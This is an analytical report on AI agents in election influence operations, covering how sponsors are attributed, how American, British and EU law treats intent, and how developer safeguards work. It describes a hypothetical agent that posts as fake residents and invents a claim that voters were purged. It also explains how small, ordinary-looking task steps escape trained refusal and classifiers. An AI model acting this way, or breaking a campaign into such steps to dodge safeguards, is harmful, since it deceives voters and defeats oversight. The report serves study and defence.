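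A known sponsor may not have chosen the issues. A customer might order articles about a particular mine, or ask an agency to improve a government's image and let its staff choose the subjects. The staff could then leave that choice to an agent. The EEAS found that hardly anyone besides the X accounts was amplifying the two campaigns' posts, which suggested that the accounts had received a list of posts to boost and had not found them on their own. An agent that browsed the platform and picked its own posts could leave a more varied pattern, and analysts would lose this clue about who chose the posts.

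### Inferring a sponsor from the causes it favours

Analysts have often started by asking who benefits. If a network keeps attacking one government and praising its rival, the rival or its supporters become suspects. NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (2026) tests a framework that combines this contextual evidence with technical and behavioural evidence. EUvsDisinfo, the EU diplomatic service's disinformation project, lists funding records and shared infrastructure as technical indicators, and coordinated messages and republishing patterns as behavioural ones. The NATO centre's framework also includes levels of confidence and a spectrum of state responsibility, since a government can tolerate or encourage an operation without ordering it.

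A favoured cause is useful evidence only if other operators would be unlikely to favour it. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(S \mid I)}{P(\text{not } S \mid I)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(I \mid S)}{P(I \mid \text{not } S)}$$

Here *S* means that a particular government sponsors the network, and *I* means that the network presses a particular issue, say a border dispute.

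Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance that the government is the sponsor. The analyst expects a network working for that government to press the dispute 80% of the time, and any other network 10% of the time. If the network does press it, the probability that the government is the sponsor rises to 67%.

Now suppose that the other operators use agents that look for divisive issues, and that the border dispute is one of the most divisive. Their networks might press the dispute 60% of the time. The same observation would then raise the probability from 20% to only 25%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a mistake an analyst could make. Someone who kept using the old 10% figure would report a probability of 67% when it should be 25%, and an innocent government would have trouble proving that it wasn't responsible.

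This error is possible without agents too. Anthropic noted that some stories from the Bangladeshi fake-news operation also served Indian geopolitical interests, but it found no evidence that any state had directed or funded the work. An analyst who saw only the stories could have suspected either India or the Awami League, the party the stories promoted.

An operation's technical quality is also becoming a less useful clue. In its report's section on hacking, Anthropic writes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", because AI now lets individuals do work that used to require a well-funded team. The same probably applies to an influence operation in 20 languages.

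### What the content can still show

An agent that chooses its own disputes must still take a side in them, unless its operator is happy for it to take both. A network that supports the same side across many disputes over a long period therefore still provides evidence about who sponsors it. Euronews (2025) reported on fake sites that used AI to slant genuine news, much as the French network did. Researchers at Recorded Future found at least 200 of these sites, 141 of which posed as French outlets, and attributed them to Storm-1516. The sites consistently promoted anti-Western narratives as part of a pro-Russian campaign, so their content fits far fewer sponsors than LKM's does.

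According to the EEAS, Storm-1516 began targeting Armenia in April 2025, more than a year before the country's parliamentary election in June 2026. It turned to Moldova as that country's September election approached, then went back to Armenia. An agent that followed engagement figures would tend to arrive when people were already arguing. An operation that starts a year ahead and returns after an interruption looks more like the work of someone planning around the election date.

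Posts that react to events are weaker evidence of who runs a network, because a foreign ministry, an advertising agency and an unsupervised agent can all respond to the same riot on the same evening. The EEAS found that specific events, especially breaking news and elections, triggered nearly half of the incidents it recorded in 2025.

Anthropic counted 318 articles about Congo in LKM's network and called this a heavy focus, although they made up less than 4% of the total. Without counts for the other countries, it is impossible to tell whether 318 is unusually high. The articles' consistency is more persuasive, since they typically supported the Congolese government's position on mineral deals and on Rwanda. In the first few weeks, most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts also had links to Congo.

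That would fit a customer who supported the Congolese government. It would also fit a mining investor, a politician's private backer, or an agency trying to attract any of them. Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed the work.

There is little evidence that an agent chose Congo as a topic. Anthropic describes prompts with a fixed format, exact character limits and three or four links to other articles on the site, which suggests routine production from a template. But the network's Congo page was its most shared account in those first weeks. An agent tracking shares could have responded to that early success by producing more about Congo, without any customer asking for it. The published articles would look much the same whether an agent or a customer had chosen the topic.

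### What attribution bodies have said about agents

The EEAS recorded 540 incidents in 2025, attributing 29% to Russia and 6% to China. It left the other 65% unattributed, although they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. It uses the term "information manipulation set" for a collection of behaviours, tools and resources that seems to come from one source. Grouping activity this way lets analysts follow Operation Overload for years without claiming to know who runs it.

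Of these incidents, 147 involved AI, up from 41 in 2024. The EEAS's section on AI covers writing, translation, voice cloning, images, video and mass distribution, but not the choice of targets. The section describes the aim as "not precision but presence", with a steady stream of content that may have no clearly defined audience. Elsewhere in the report, the EEAS calls the choice of countries, events and individuals a sign of deliberate planning.

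These two statements are compatible if people choose the targets and use software to produce content in bulk, which fits most known cases. They would be harder to reconcile if an agent chose the targets from engagement figures. The pattern of targets could still look deliberate, but it would partly reflect what audiences had responded to and might reveal little about the sponsor's strategy.

Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, similarly describes AI as a force multiplier that makes content cheaper, more plentiful and more personal. The paper, written for a Helsinki research centre on hybrid threats, says Chinese operations are hard to trace because they use complex networks of companies, influencers and other individuals. Its data collection ended in September 2025, and the EEAS covered 2025, so neither could cover the agent networks that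 officials described in September 2026.

Outsiders may therefore still have good reason to presume that a person chose the issue. But that presumption applies only to the operations known so far, so they should look for evidence of a person's choice in each new case.

### Evidence that does not depend on the message

A network that argues every side still needs someone to pay for hosting, accounts and computing power, and even a small payment can help identify the people behind it. *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (All Eyes on Wagner, 2026) draws on two invoices from April and May 2026 for basic AI subscriptions, each for a little over €20. The invoices listed two email addresses and a billing address in Madrid where tourists can rent apartments. Other accounts associated with the email addresses led to one man, who coordinated influence work in the Central African Republic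 for a Russian organisation called Politology.

The invoices identified an operator, while the evidence about the sponsor came from internal Politology documents leaked to the newspaper *The Continent*. The documents showed that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken control of the organisation's operations and finances. They also included budgets and a list of articles that Politology had paid media outlets to publish.

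OpenAI's records added a third kind of evidence. After the investigators shared the invoices, the company linked the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts, which it suspended. It reported that the users had mainly translated and summarised press reviews and researched open sources. None of this evidence relied on guessing the sponsor from the content, but it did not show who had picked the targets either. The users could have translated press reviews to help someone choose an issue, or to keep a manager informed about one already chosen.

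Provider records are often revealing because users talk to a model as they would to a colleague. According to Anthropic, staff of three Iranian institutions hid their location when they registered for Claude, but then repeatedly named their cities, employers and roles in conversation. Their documents also carried the institutions' branding.

Infrastructure sometimes leads all the way to a sponsor. In the CGTN case, the EEAS reports that a state-owned company set up by CGTN and its parent broadcaster had registered the main domain. LKM's infrastructure led only to an advertising agency. The next link would be a contract or a bank transfer, which Anthropic could not see. For this reason, the EEAS wants analysts to work more closely with police, regulators and financial investigators.

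Stored instructions may be the most direct evidence. In the operation that used the persona "Deadshot", the operator had Claude write testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, with restrictions to keep any mention of the United Arab Emirates out of both speeches, so the public text concealed the sponsor. But Anthropic found that the operator's doctrine file listed senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work.

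Such files have limits as evidence. In the Iranian exile network, staff often wrote "per our contract" and mentioned the movement's leaders, and committees approved their material. Anthropic considered central direction likely but could not verify its extent. The shared memory files also do not show who wrote a rule, unless the platform kept a history of changes.

### What an agent's logs could prove

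Agents could make it easier to establish who chose the issue. A person who picks a grievance on a hunch may never write down why, and may later have good reason to give a false account. If an agent's software keeps its inputs and outputs, the log can show the goal it received, the disputes it found, the figures it compared, when it switched from one dispute to another, and whether a person sent it a message before the switch. A single operator with an agent could therefore leave a more detailed record than the Internet Research Agency, which left memos because it had managers, shifts and hundreds of employees.

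A log is better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. When an agent writes that it chose a dispute because it would divide voters, that explanation is also text generated by the model, and may not describe what determined the choice. The sequence of inputs and actions is better evidence. If the agent read figures for five subjects and then posted only about the most popular one, investigators can compare that with its behaviour on other days, or run the same model on the same inputs.

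All this works only if someone has the log and is willing to share it. NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, an earlier version of the centre's framework, points out that different organisations have access to different data. The developer of a hosted model may have the prompts and replies, while a social media platform has the posts and the accounts that saw them. The operator's own software may hold the only copy of the engagement figures that the agent used. The observatory proposed by Schroeder and colleagues would give these organisations somewhere to combine their evidence.

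When a campaign runs on an open-weight model, the operator may have the only logs, or may not have kept any. Investigators can use logs on a private machine only if they seize them, someone leaks them, or the operator hands them over. Such logs might, for example, settle the dispute over whether IntelEye's network was really research. But an operator who volunteers logs can edit them first, and there is no developer's copy to compare them with.

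The developer's copy has a different weakness, because the public usually has to take the developer's word for what it contains. Anthropic published a sample of LKM's fake outlets but not the full prompts, perhaps for good reasons such as the privacy of people named in them. The prompts might show whether the agency's staff typed in a political angle for each country or let the software find one. If each job included a customer's name or brief, the prompts might even identify a sponsor. If each included only a country and a political slant, investigators would need the agency's contracts and bank records to identify one.

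## Intent in law: one campaign tested against American, British and European rules

Suppose investigators have the contract, the bank transfers and the agent's complete logs, and nobody disputes who ran a campaign or who paid for it. Prosecutors still have to show that those facts amount to an offence, and most of the relevant offences depend on what a particular person knew or intended. If the agent chose which grievance to exploit and made up the lie, perhaps no person had either in mind.

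### The consultant's campaign

A foreign government hires a consultant who is a citizen and resident of the country it wants to influence. The consultant gives an AI agent social media accounts in the names of invented local residents and tells it to lower trust in the country's election authority. The agent studies the country and chooses an old ethnic grievance. It then falsely posts that the authority has secretly struck thousands of voters from one minority off the electoral register. The consultant conceals the client, but does not ask for lies or read the posts before they appear.

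Call this the basic case. Two changes to it test how much the consultant's state of mind matters:

- In the foreseen case, the consultant knew from the start that the agent would probably pick an ethnic dispute and make something up.
- In the engagement case, the client said only that it wanted a large local audience, and the consultant told the agent to get as many replies and shares as possible. The agent arrived at the same grievance and the same lie by comparing response rates, as the shop's agent did with its three topics.

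Lawyers distinguish several states of mind. A person intends a result if they aim at it, and is reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk of causing it. A person who fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed is only negligent. In the basic case, the consultant intends to cause distrust but does not intend the lie.

The agent itself can't be a defendant, a co-conspirator or an accomplice, because none of these legal systems treats software as a person.

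### American law and the hidden client

Conspiracy to defraud the United States requires at least two people to agree to obstruct a lawful function of the federal government by dishonest means. The consultant can conspire with the foreign official who placed the order, but not with the AI agent.

In the Internet Research Agency case, the U.S. Department of Justice said the defendants obstructed the work of three federal bodies that administer rules on disclosing foreign involvement: the Federal Election Commission, the State Department and the Justice Department itself. The dishonest means included unreported election spending, failure to register as foreign agents and false statements on visa applications. The agency ran pages about race and immigration, but the crime would have been the same if the pages had covered other subjects.

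Concord Management and Consulting, which prosecutors described as part of the agency's main source of funding, asked the court to dismiss the charge. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* lists its four arguments: the indictment described no interference with a lawful government function, it did not allege wilfulness, the law was too vague, and the government had lost no property. Judge Dabney Friedrich rejected all four. JURIST's *Judge allows Mueller case against Russia firm to proceed* (2018) reported that she found it enough, at that stage, to allege that the defendants had agreed to conduct that would violate disclosure requirements. According to Courthouse News, she answered the vagueness argument by saying that the law is narrow enough because it requires both an intent to defraud and some "deceit, craft or trickery".

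According to emptywheel's *Trump Appointee Dabney Friedrich Continues to Trounce the Trolls' Hopes* (2018), the judge warned prosecutors in the ruling that they would still have to prove Concord knew it was interfering with government functions. They dropped the case against Concord in March 2020, shortly before trial, so they never had to prove this.

The outcome for the consultant depends on an agreement made before the agent posted anything. If the consultant and the official agreed to hide the client from federal agencies entitled to know, they committed the crime in both the basic and foreseen cases, and in the engagement case if that work also had to be disclosed. If the consultant had never heard of any disclosure rules, prosecutors would struggle in all three cases. Lowering trust in an election authority would not be enough for a conviction by itself, especially because this law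 protects the federal government, while state and local officials run most American elections.

**Election spending.** American law bans foreign nationals from spending money to influence federal elections. The Internet Research Agency's conduct fitted this ban well because its staff bought political advertisements and, by 2016, were supporting one presidential candidate and disparaging another. The consultant's campaign mentions no candidate. The court that upheld the ban in *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (2011) read it as allowing foreigners to speak about issues as long as they don't expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat, so the ban probably doesn't cover the campaign in any of the three cases.

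The agent could have brought the campaign within the ban without anyone noticing. If it had decided to discredit the authority by urging voters to defeat a member of Congress who defended it, the foreign government's money would have paid for what the ban prohibits. But a criminal conviction requires a knowing and wilful violation, and a consultant who hadn't seen the posts could deny both.

**Registration.** The Foreign Agents Registration Act uses "agent" in its older sense of a person who works for someone else, here the consultant. Such a person must register with the Justice Department and report truthfully on the work and the income from it. Political activity is one of the things that trigger this duty. The act defines it as anything the person believes or intends will influence the American public on matters such as government policy. The consultant's instruction probably meets that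 definition in the basic and foreseen cases.

In the engagement case, the consultant may have had no such belief or intention. But the act also covers publicity agents, who spread information of any kind for a foreign client. A consultant who runs accounts for a foreign government would probably still have to register, unless the work counted as private and nonpolitical commerce, which would be hard to argue when the client is a government.

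Failure to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act is generally a crime only if it is wilful. Even then, prosecutors may choose not to charge it, and in February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told them to limit criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage. Registration is also only a disclosure rule, so a consultant who registered and labelled the posts properly could go on attacking the election authority.

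None of these three rules punishes the false claim about the electoral register, and the First Amendment makes it difficult for any American law to do so. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and declined to hold that false statements are generally unprotected. Defamation law covers some falsehoods, but a government body can't sue for libel, and the agent didn't accuse any individual.

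If the agent had accused a named senior official of removing the voters, that official could sue, but would have to prove "actual malice". *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) explains that this means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The consultant in the basic case could deny both knowledge and recklessness. The consultant in the foreseen case would have a much weaker defence, having expected the agent to make something up.

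Friedrich avoided this problem in the Concord case by treating the charge as one of deceiving the government. She held that deceptive statements, such as claims to be American, did not turn it into a First Amendment case. In a footnote that emptywheel reproduces, she added that even if the indictment involved protected speech, the country's interest in limiting foreign participation in its self-government "might well sustain the charge". That reasoning is easier to apply to a Russian company than to an American consultant, who has full rights to speak about American elections.

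### Foreign interference in Britain

Britain's *National Security Act 2023* comes closer to punishing the campaign itself. Its offence of foreign interference carries up to 14 years in prison. In its two main forms, the offence requires prohibited conduct, a link between that conduct and a foreign power, and either intent to cause an "interference effect" or recklessness about whether there will be one.

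The foreign link is easy to prove here because the consultant knows who is paying. The other two elements are harder to prove, and the agent's choices affect each differently.

Prohibited conduct can be a crime, coercion or a misrepresentation. A representation counts as a misrepresentation only if a reasonable person would consider it false or misleading in a way that matters to the interference effect, and the person making it knows or intends that it is false or misleading. Recklessness about the truth is not enough, even in the version of the offence that covers recklessness about the interference effect.

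In the basic case, the agent's lie doesn't satisfy this element because the consultant didn't know about it. Even in the foreseen case, a defence lawyer could argue that expecting some lie is different from knowing that a particular statement is false.

But prosecutors don't need to rely on the lie, because the act also counts misrepresentations about identity or purpose, and the consultant supplied the accounts of invented residents. In *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation*, a barrister's review for Parliament, Hall (2025) describes the provision as designed to catch bots, false online identities and other social media trickery. The provision also covers true information if posts that seem to express ordinary citizens' concerns are really a front for a foreign power. So all three versions of the campaign involve prohibited conduct if the false identities mattered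 to the effect. They probably did, because readers would have been warier of posts they knew came from a foreign government's contractor.

This would be less certain if the agent itself had invented the residents, as agents did in some of the networks reported in September 2026. The consultant could then argue that no person had made the misrepresentation. A court would probably consider whether the consultant had ordered or expected false accounts, but the act is written for a person with knowledge or intent.

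### Is distrust an interference effect?

The *National Security Act 2023* lists six interference effects, including affecting the exercise of public functions, interfering with whether or how people take part in an election, and prejudicing the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. Loss of trust is not on the list, and in Hall's view none of the six is broad enough to cover a general decline in it: "Simply causing people to distrust the authorities is not an interference effect." The version of the act current in August 2026 lists the same six effects.

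The consultant in the basic case asked for exactly what Hall considers outside the definition. Hall does think that spreading distrust could be part of a longer course of conduct with a prohibited aim, such as alienating voters so that they don't take part in elections. But much would then depend on convincing proof of an overall plan. The official who hired the consultant may have had such a plan without telling the consultant.

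Here the agent's choice of grievance and lie works against the consultant, because it makes the interference effect fairly clear. People who believe that the authority has removed them from the register may not bother to go to the polling station, and that would be interference with an election. If the agent had instead attacked the authority over the cost of its new offices, it would have spread distrust without any obvious effect on who voted, so an interference effect would have been doubtful.

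The consultant didn't intend that, but recklessness is enough. In English criminal law, people are reckless if they are aware of a risk and take it when this is unreasonable in the circumstances they know of. The consultant need not have foreseen the particular grievance, only that the campaign might interfere with how people voted. Someone who sets out to discredit an election authority would have trouble persuading a jury that they never thought of this. The basic case is therefore probably an offence, and the prosecution would have a stronger argument in the foreseen case. The act doesn't require prosecutors to show that anyone stayed at home.

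A court could decide the engagement case either way. A consultant who never considered that chasing replies might affect an election is not reckless, even if the risk would have been obvious to others. Emails, earlier campaigns or a warning from a colleague could prove that the consultant was aware of the risk. A consultant who knew how engagement-seeking agents tend to behave, and wondered why a foreign government wanted a large audience in Britain before an election, would find it hard to deny recklessness.

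As written, the law makes the official easier to convict than the consultant. A further form of the offence covers someone who takes part in a course of conduct, intends it to have an interference effect, and intends or believes that another person will engage in prohibited conduct. Hall's example is an electrician at a foreign power's troll farm who knows what the place is for and means to help. An official who paid for the fake residents, hoping to depress turnout, would fit this description even without doing any of the online work. But the provision requires another person, so if the official had instructed an AI agent directly, prosecutors would have to rely on the main forms of the offence.

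### Other British routes

A British law passed in 2026 may make all these questions unnecessary for some clients. It lets ministers designate bodies engaged in state threat activity and makes it an offence to support or assist such a body or to obtain material benefits from it, according to a government factsheet on the *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026*. According to Baker McKenzie's *UK National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* (2026), the first designations took effect on 17 July 2026 and cover Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the Islamic Movement of Companions of the Right and Russia's GRU Volunteer Corps.

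The factsheet compares the new offences to those on dealing with foreign intelligence services, which require much less than intent. Hall explains that people can be guilty of assisting such a service if their conduct is likely to help it materially and they ought reasonably to know this. Taking its money can also be an offence, except as reasonable payment for lawful goods or services. If the consultant's client were an intelligence service, even the engagement case might be a crime, because the consultant's guilt would depend on who the client was rather than on what the agent chose to post.

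Britain also has a registration scheme. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, anyone who arranges to carry out political influence activities in the country at a foreign power's direction must register the arrangement. The basic and foreseen cases would almost certainly require registration. The engagement case might not, if the client really asked for nothing political.

### Sending a message known to be false

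Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a person commits the false communications offence if they send a message conveying information they "know[] to be false", intend it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to a likely audience, and have no reasonable excuse. Recklessness is not enough for this offence, but it is for the offence of sending threats two sections later, so Parliament evidently could have included it.

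Using an agent to write and send the posts is no defence in itself. A person also "sends" a message by causing someone or something to send it, regardless of who created the content. The consultant caused the agent to post, so the sending element is met in every version.

The campaign does not meet the offence's requirements of knowledge and intent. In the basic and engagement cases, the consultant did not know what the posts said, let alone that they were false. In the foreseen case, the consultant expected a lie but had not seen one, and expecting that a future statement will probably be false is a weak substitute for knowing that it is. Even if a court accepted that expectation as knowledge, the prosecution would still have to prove that the consultant intended to harm readers. The claim about the register might well frighten members of the minority, but the consultant's aim was to make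 people distrust an institution.

The position changes if the consultant checks the accounts after a week, realises that the claim is false and lets the agent keep repeating it. From then on, the consultant is knowingly causing false messages to be sent. That satisfies the knowledge requirement, although prosecutors would still have to prove an intention to harm. It would also satisfy the knowledge test for misrepresentation in the foreign interference offence.

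An individual outside the United Kingdom commits the offence only if they habitually live in England, Wales or Northern Ireland, and a company only if it was formed there, so the offence doesn't cover a foreign official acting from their own country. A company's officers can be guilty through neglect alone, but only if the company itself commits the offence, which probably requires someone in it to have the necessary knowledge and intent. Careless supervision of an AI agent is therefore probably not enough by itself.

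### European rules that look at effects

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, depends less on intent. It prohibits the use of AI systems that employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. A regulator therefore does not have to show that anyone intended the distortion. Under the act's recitals, which explain its purpose, the ban does not require an intention to cause significant harm either. It covers companies that supply such systems and those that use them professionally, so it could apply to the consultant.

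The remaining conditions are demanding, however. The techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to.

Lower trust is a change of opinion, so it doesn't meet these conditions unless it also changes what people do. The claim about the register could do that by persuading someone not to vote. It is less clear that a lost vote is significant harm, because the recitals' examples are serious effects on physical health, psychological health and financial interests. If the posts led to attacks on members of the minority or on election staff, the harm would be obvious, but the regulator would have to connect the violence to the campaign.

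To enforce a rule about effects, a regulator also needs evidence of an effect, and researchers could not find any even for the Internet Research Agency's Twitter posts. Not having to prove intent would have helped a regulator little without evidence that the posts changed anyone's decision.

The word "purposefully" may not protect the consultant, even though nobody told the agent to manipulate. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 take into account systems that learn manipulative techniques without their developer or user having planned it. A network of invented residents spreading an invented story is also more naturally described as deception than as subtle manipulation. Foreseeability still matters, because under the recitals an intention to distort behaviour should not be presumed when the cause was outside the control of the provider or user and they could not reasonably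 have foreseen it. That could help the consultant in the engagement case but would not help the one in the foreseen case.

If the ban does apply, a regulator can impose a fine, but there is no prison sentence. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

The consultant's intent is irrelevant under the EU's Digital Services Act because its systemic risk duties fall on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must regularly assess the risks their services create, including actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and elections. They must also consider how fake accounts and automated use contribute to such risks, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them. These duties are the same for all three versions of the campaign.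 In December 2024, the Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had properly managed such risks around Romania's presidential election. It did not first have to establish who had ordered any particular post.

The duty is to manage risk, so a platform could meet it and still fail to stop this campaign. The consultant would face no penalty under the act whether or not the platform complied.

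Britain's duties for platforms differ because they depend partly on the criminal offence. The government made foreign interference a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, so platforms have to deal with content that amounts to it. In principle, they must decide whether there is a foreign link, a misrepresentation and an intended or risked effect, questions that would take a court weeks. Hall calls it "fanciful" to expect thinly staffed companies to study the regulator's summary of the law, and expects that in practice they will ignore the foreign link and enforce their own rules against coordinated fake accounts.

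### Judging the agent by an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin, law professors at Yale, propose a more general solution. They assume that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so laws that depend on intention could leave the use of AI unpunished. They argue that people should not be able to lower their legal duties by replacing a human worker with an AI agent.

They propose that where the law requires intention, it should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They would also hold the people responsible for the program to an objective standard. If a human actor would be liable only for recklessness, knowledge or purpose, those who design, maintain and use an AI program would be liable for failing to take reasonable care. Where the law already sets a stricter standard for humans, that standard would apply to them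 too.

Under this approach, liability in the basic case would depend more on how the consultant managed the agent than on what the consultant knew about the lie. The consultant sent an agent to attack a public institution through fake accounts, set no limits on its subjects or accuracy, and read nothing before publication. That falls well short of reasonable care. The foreseen case is worse. It is close to an example in Ayres and Balkin's essay, in which someone designs a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure without caring whether it is true. They would treat that as actual malice.

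In the engagement case, the outcome would depend on what a reasonable consultant should know about agents. Relevant evidence includes the research on Twitter's feed and experiments such as those by El and Zou, in which models trained to win an audience became somewhat more populist. A consultant could once have said that nobody would expect an agent seeking replies to start an ethnic quarrel, but each published case makes that claim less convincing.

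The essay discusses only defamation and copyright in detail, and both are mainly matters for civil courts. Using its standard to award damages to a defamed official would be a modest extension, but convicting someone of an offence that carries 14 years in prison would be a much larger one, because the law would then punish carelessness as severely as an attempt to corrupt an election.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose another way to close the gap. Courts would use a set of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and would then attribute that conduct to people. This might suit a case where an agent pursued one grievance for weeks better than a case about a single false sentence, because Gervais and Nay rely partly on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed strategies.

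*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey the law themselves, focusing on actions that would be illegal if a human performed them. Such an agent could not rely on the consultant's ignorance. If it had read information showing that the authority had removed nobody, it would have to treat the post much as a person who knew the truth would.

All these approaches eventually need somebody to hold responsible. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, who can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. Agentic AI sometimes has no identifiable human in that role. Responsibility is comparatively easy to assign in the consultant's campaign, because one person set up the accounts and gave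 the order.

### Chilled speech and unforeseeable choices

One argument against an objective standard is that it would discourage lawful speech. American courts require proof of a guilty state of mind in some speech cases for this reason. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that speakers who are unsure what the law allows, or who fear the cost of a court case, may censor themselves.

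Ayres and Balkin answer that an AI program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. That is true, but people would have to pay the damages or the fine. A small campaign group that uses an agent to write about police misconduct might stop if it could be liable for any careless error. Ayres and Balkin partly accept this by keeping the ordinary defamation rules, with some qualifications, for a human who writes a prompt and publishes the result. They don't say exactly how the rules would apply to a person whose agent writes and publishes without showing anyone, which is the situation in the basic case.

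They also consider listeners' right to receive information and don't think it changes the standard. The law does not excuse a speaker who defames someone with actual malice because others wanted to hear the speech. But that example gives less support to liability for someone who was only careless, since the speaker in it acted with actual malice.

British law already provides some evidence of the risk. Hall points out that the foreign interference offence could in theory cover journalists with foreign funding who use deception to expose corrupt officials. The Attorney General has to consent to any prosecution, and Hall is reasonably confident that borderline cases won't reach a jury. But police can investigate and arrest people who are never prosecuted, and editors and think-tank trustees may become more cautious just because the offence exists. If an offence that covers recklessness has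 this effect, one that covers negligence would presumably make them even more cautious.

The other objection is that people should not be liable for choices they could not have foreseen. The consultant could fairly say that nothing in the instruction pointed to this minority or to this lie. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, addresses a similar defence by AI developers in personal injury cases. It argues that a developer should not escape liability merely because the particular chain of events was novel, complex or obscure.

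By that reasoning, it should be enough that the consultant could foresee the general kind of harm, but a court has to decide how broadly to describe that harm. "The agent might post something harmful" is foreseeable for every agent with a social media account and would make owners liable for almost everything, while "the agent might claim that the authority had removed these voters" is so specific that hardly anyone would be liable. Something like "an agent told to discredit an institution may spread falsehoods about it" seems about right for the basic case. The engagement case needs a longer chain, from replies to politics to ethnicity and then to a lie about an election, and reasonable judges could disagree about whether the whole chain was foreseeable.

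A defence for people who took reasonable precautions would reduce both problems. Ayres and Balkin suggest one for copyright, and they cite a Senate bill from December 2023 on breaches of securities law involving AI. The bill would have removed the need to prove a guilty state of mind, but excused anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach. For a political campaign, an obvious precaution would be to have a person approve the issue and check the facts before the agent posts. That person would then have made or accepted the choice of grievance, and courts could apply the existing rules on intent.

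### Which version escapes which rule

| Rule | Basic case | Foreseen case | Engagement case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud (US) | Caught if the consultant and the official agreed to evade disclosure | Same | Same, if the work had to be disclosed |
| Ban on foreign election spending (US) | Probably escapes | Probably escapes | Probably escapes |
| Foreign agent registration (US) | Caught if the failure to register was wilful | Same | Probably the same |
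| Foreign interference (UK) | Probably caught, through recklessness | Caught, unless a court finds no interference effect | Escapes if the consultant was unaware of the risk |
| False communications (UK) | Escapes | Probably escapes | Escapes |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) (EU) | Uncertain: needs a changed decision and significant harm | Same | Same, with a better argument that the result was unforeseeable |
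| Systemic risk duties (EU) | Apply to the platform, not the consultant | Same | Same |
| Ayres and Balkin's proposed standard | Liable | Liable | Depends on what a reasonable consultant would foresee |

In the American and British rows, the case against the consultant rests mostly on the consultant's own concealment. If the accounts had openly carried the foreign government's name and the consultant had registered, there would have been no agreement to evade disclosure and no misrepresentation of identity. Prosecutors in either country would then have had very little to charge the consultant with, even if the agent had chosen the same grievance and told the same lie.

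## Developer safeguards when the request names no target

If the consultant's agent runs on a model that its developer hosts, the developer may be able to stop the campaign long before it reaches a court. Developers use several protections so that one can catch what another misses, an approach that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) calls "defense in depth". The four that matter most for influence campaigns are usage rules, the model's training to refuse, automated classifiers, and investigators who can ban accounts.

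The consultant's order to lower trust in the election authority is easier for these protections to recognize as misuse than an order to get as many replies as possible, because the first names an institution to attack and the second could come from any shop.

### What each layer examines

Usage rules are terms that customers accept. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists bans on deceptive political campaigns, fake digital content meant to influence political discourse, and misleading information about voting. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (version of 29 October 2025) ban political campaigning and lobbying altogether.

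These rules apply to what a customer does with the model, whoever picked the subject. The consultant breaks them in every version of the campaign by posting as invented residents. The shop whose agent drifts towards immigration is a harder case, because it posts under its own name and isn't campaigning for anyone. Either way, the rules have no effect until somebody notices a breach.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can do so at any step of a task, so an agent could stop at step 40 even if it accepted the job at step 1. But the model can judge only the text it has at that moment, which by step 40 may be a request for twenty comments about a school closure. Whether the comments are harmful depends on who will appear to have written them and why the agent picked the school, and the model may no longer have that information in its memory.

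Classifiers, which are separate programs that scan prompts and replies for signs of a violation, have a similar problem with small tasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of prompts that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context, such as requests to translate a text, change some code or build a website. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the activity it investigates falls into this zone.

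Investigators can supply the missing context by comparing accounts with one another and with posts on social media. But they need a reason to start looking, and they usually find an operation after it has begun.

| Layer | What it examines | What is left when the prompt has only a broad goal |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | The customer's use of the model as a whole | The rule still applies, but somebody has to notice the breach |
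| Trained refusal | The text the model has at each step | Small tasks that look ordinary, unless the earlier steps are still in memory |
| Classifiers | Prompts and replies | Later steps, if their text shows signs of a violation |
| Investigators | Groups of accounts, their history and public posts | Most of the evidence, but often only after posting has begun |

### Anthropic's refusal tests

In April 2026, Anthropic published results from three kinds of test. In the simplest, it gave its models 600 single prompts about elections. The models had to refuse the harmful half, such as requests for election misinformation, and help with the legitimate half, such as requests for campaign material. Without the legitimate prompts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8% of the time, or about one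 mistake in 600.

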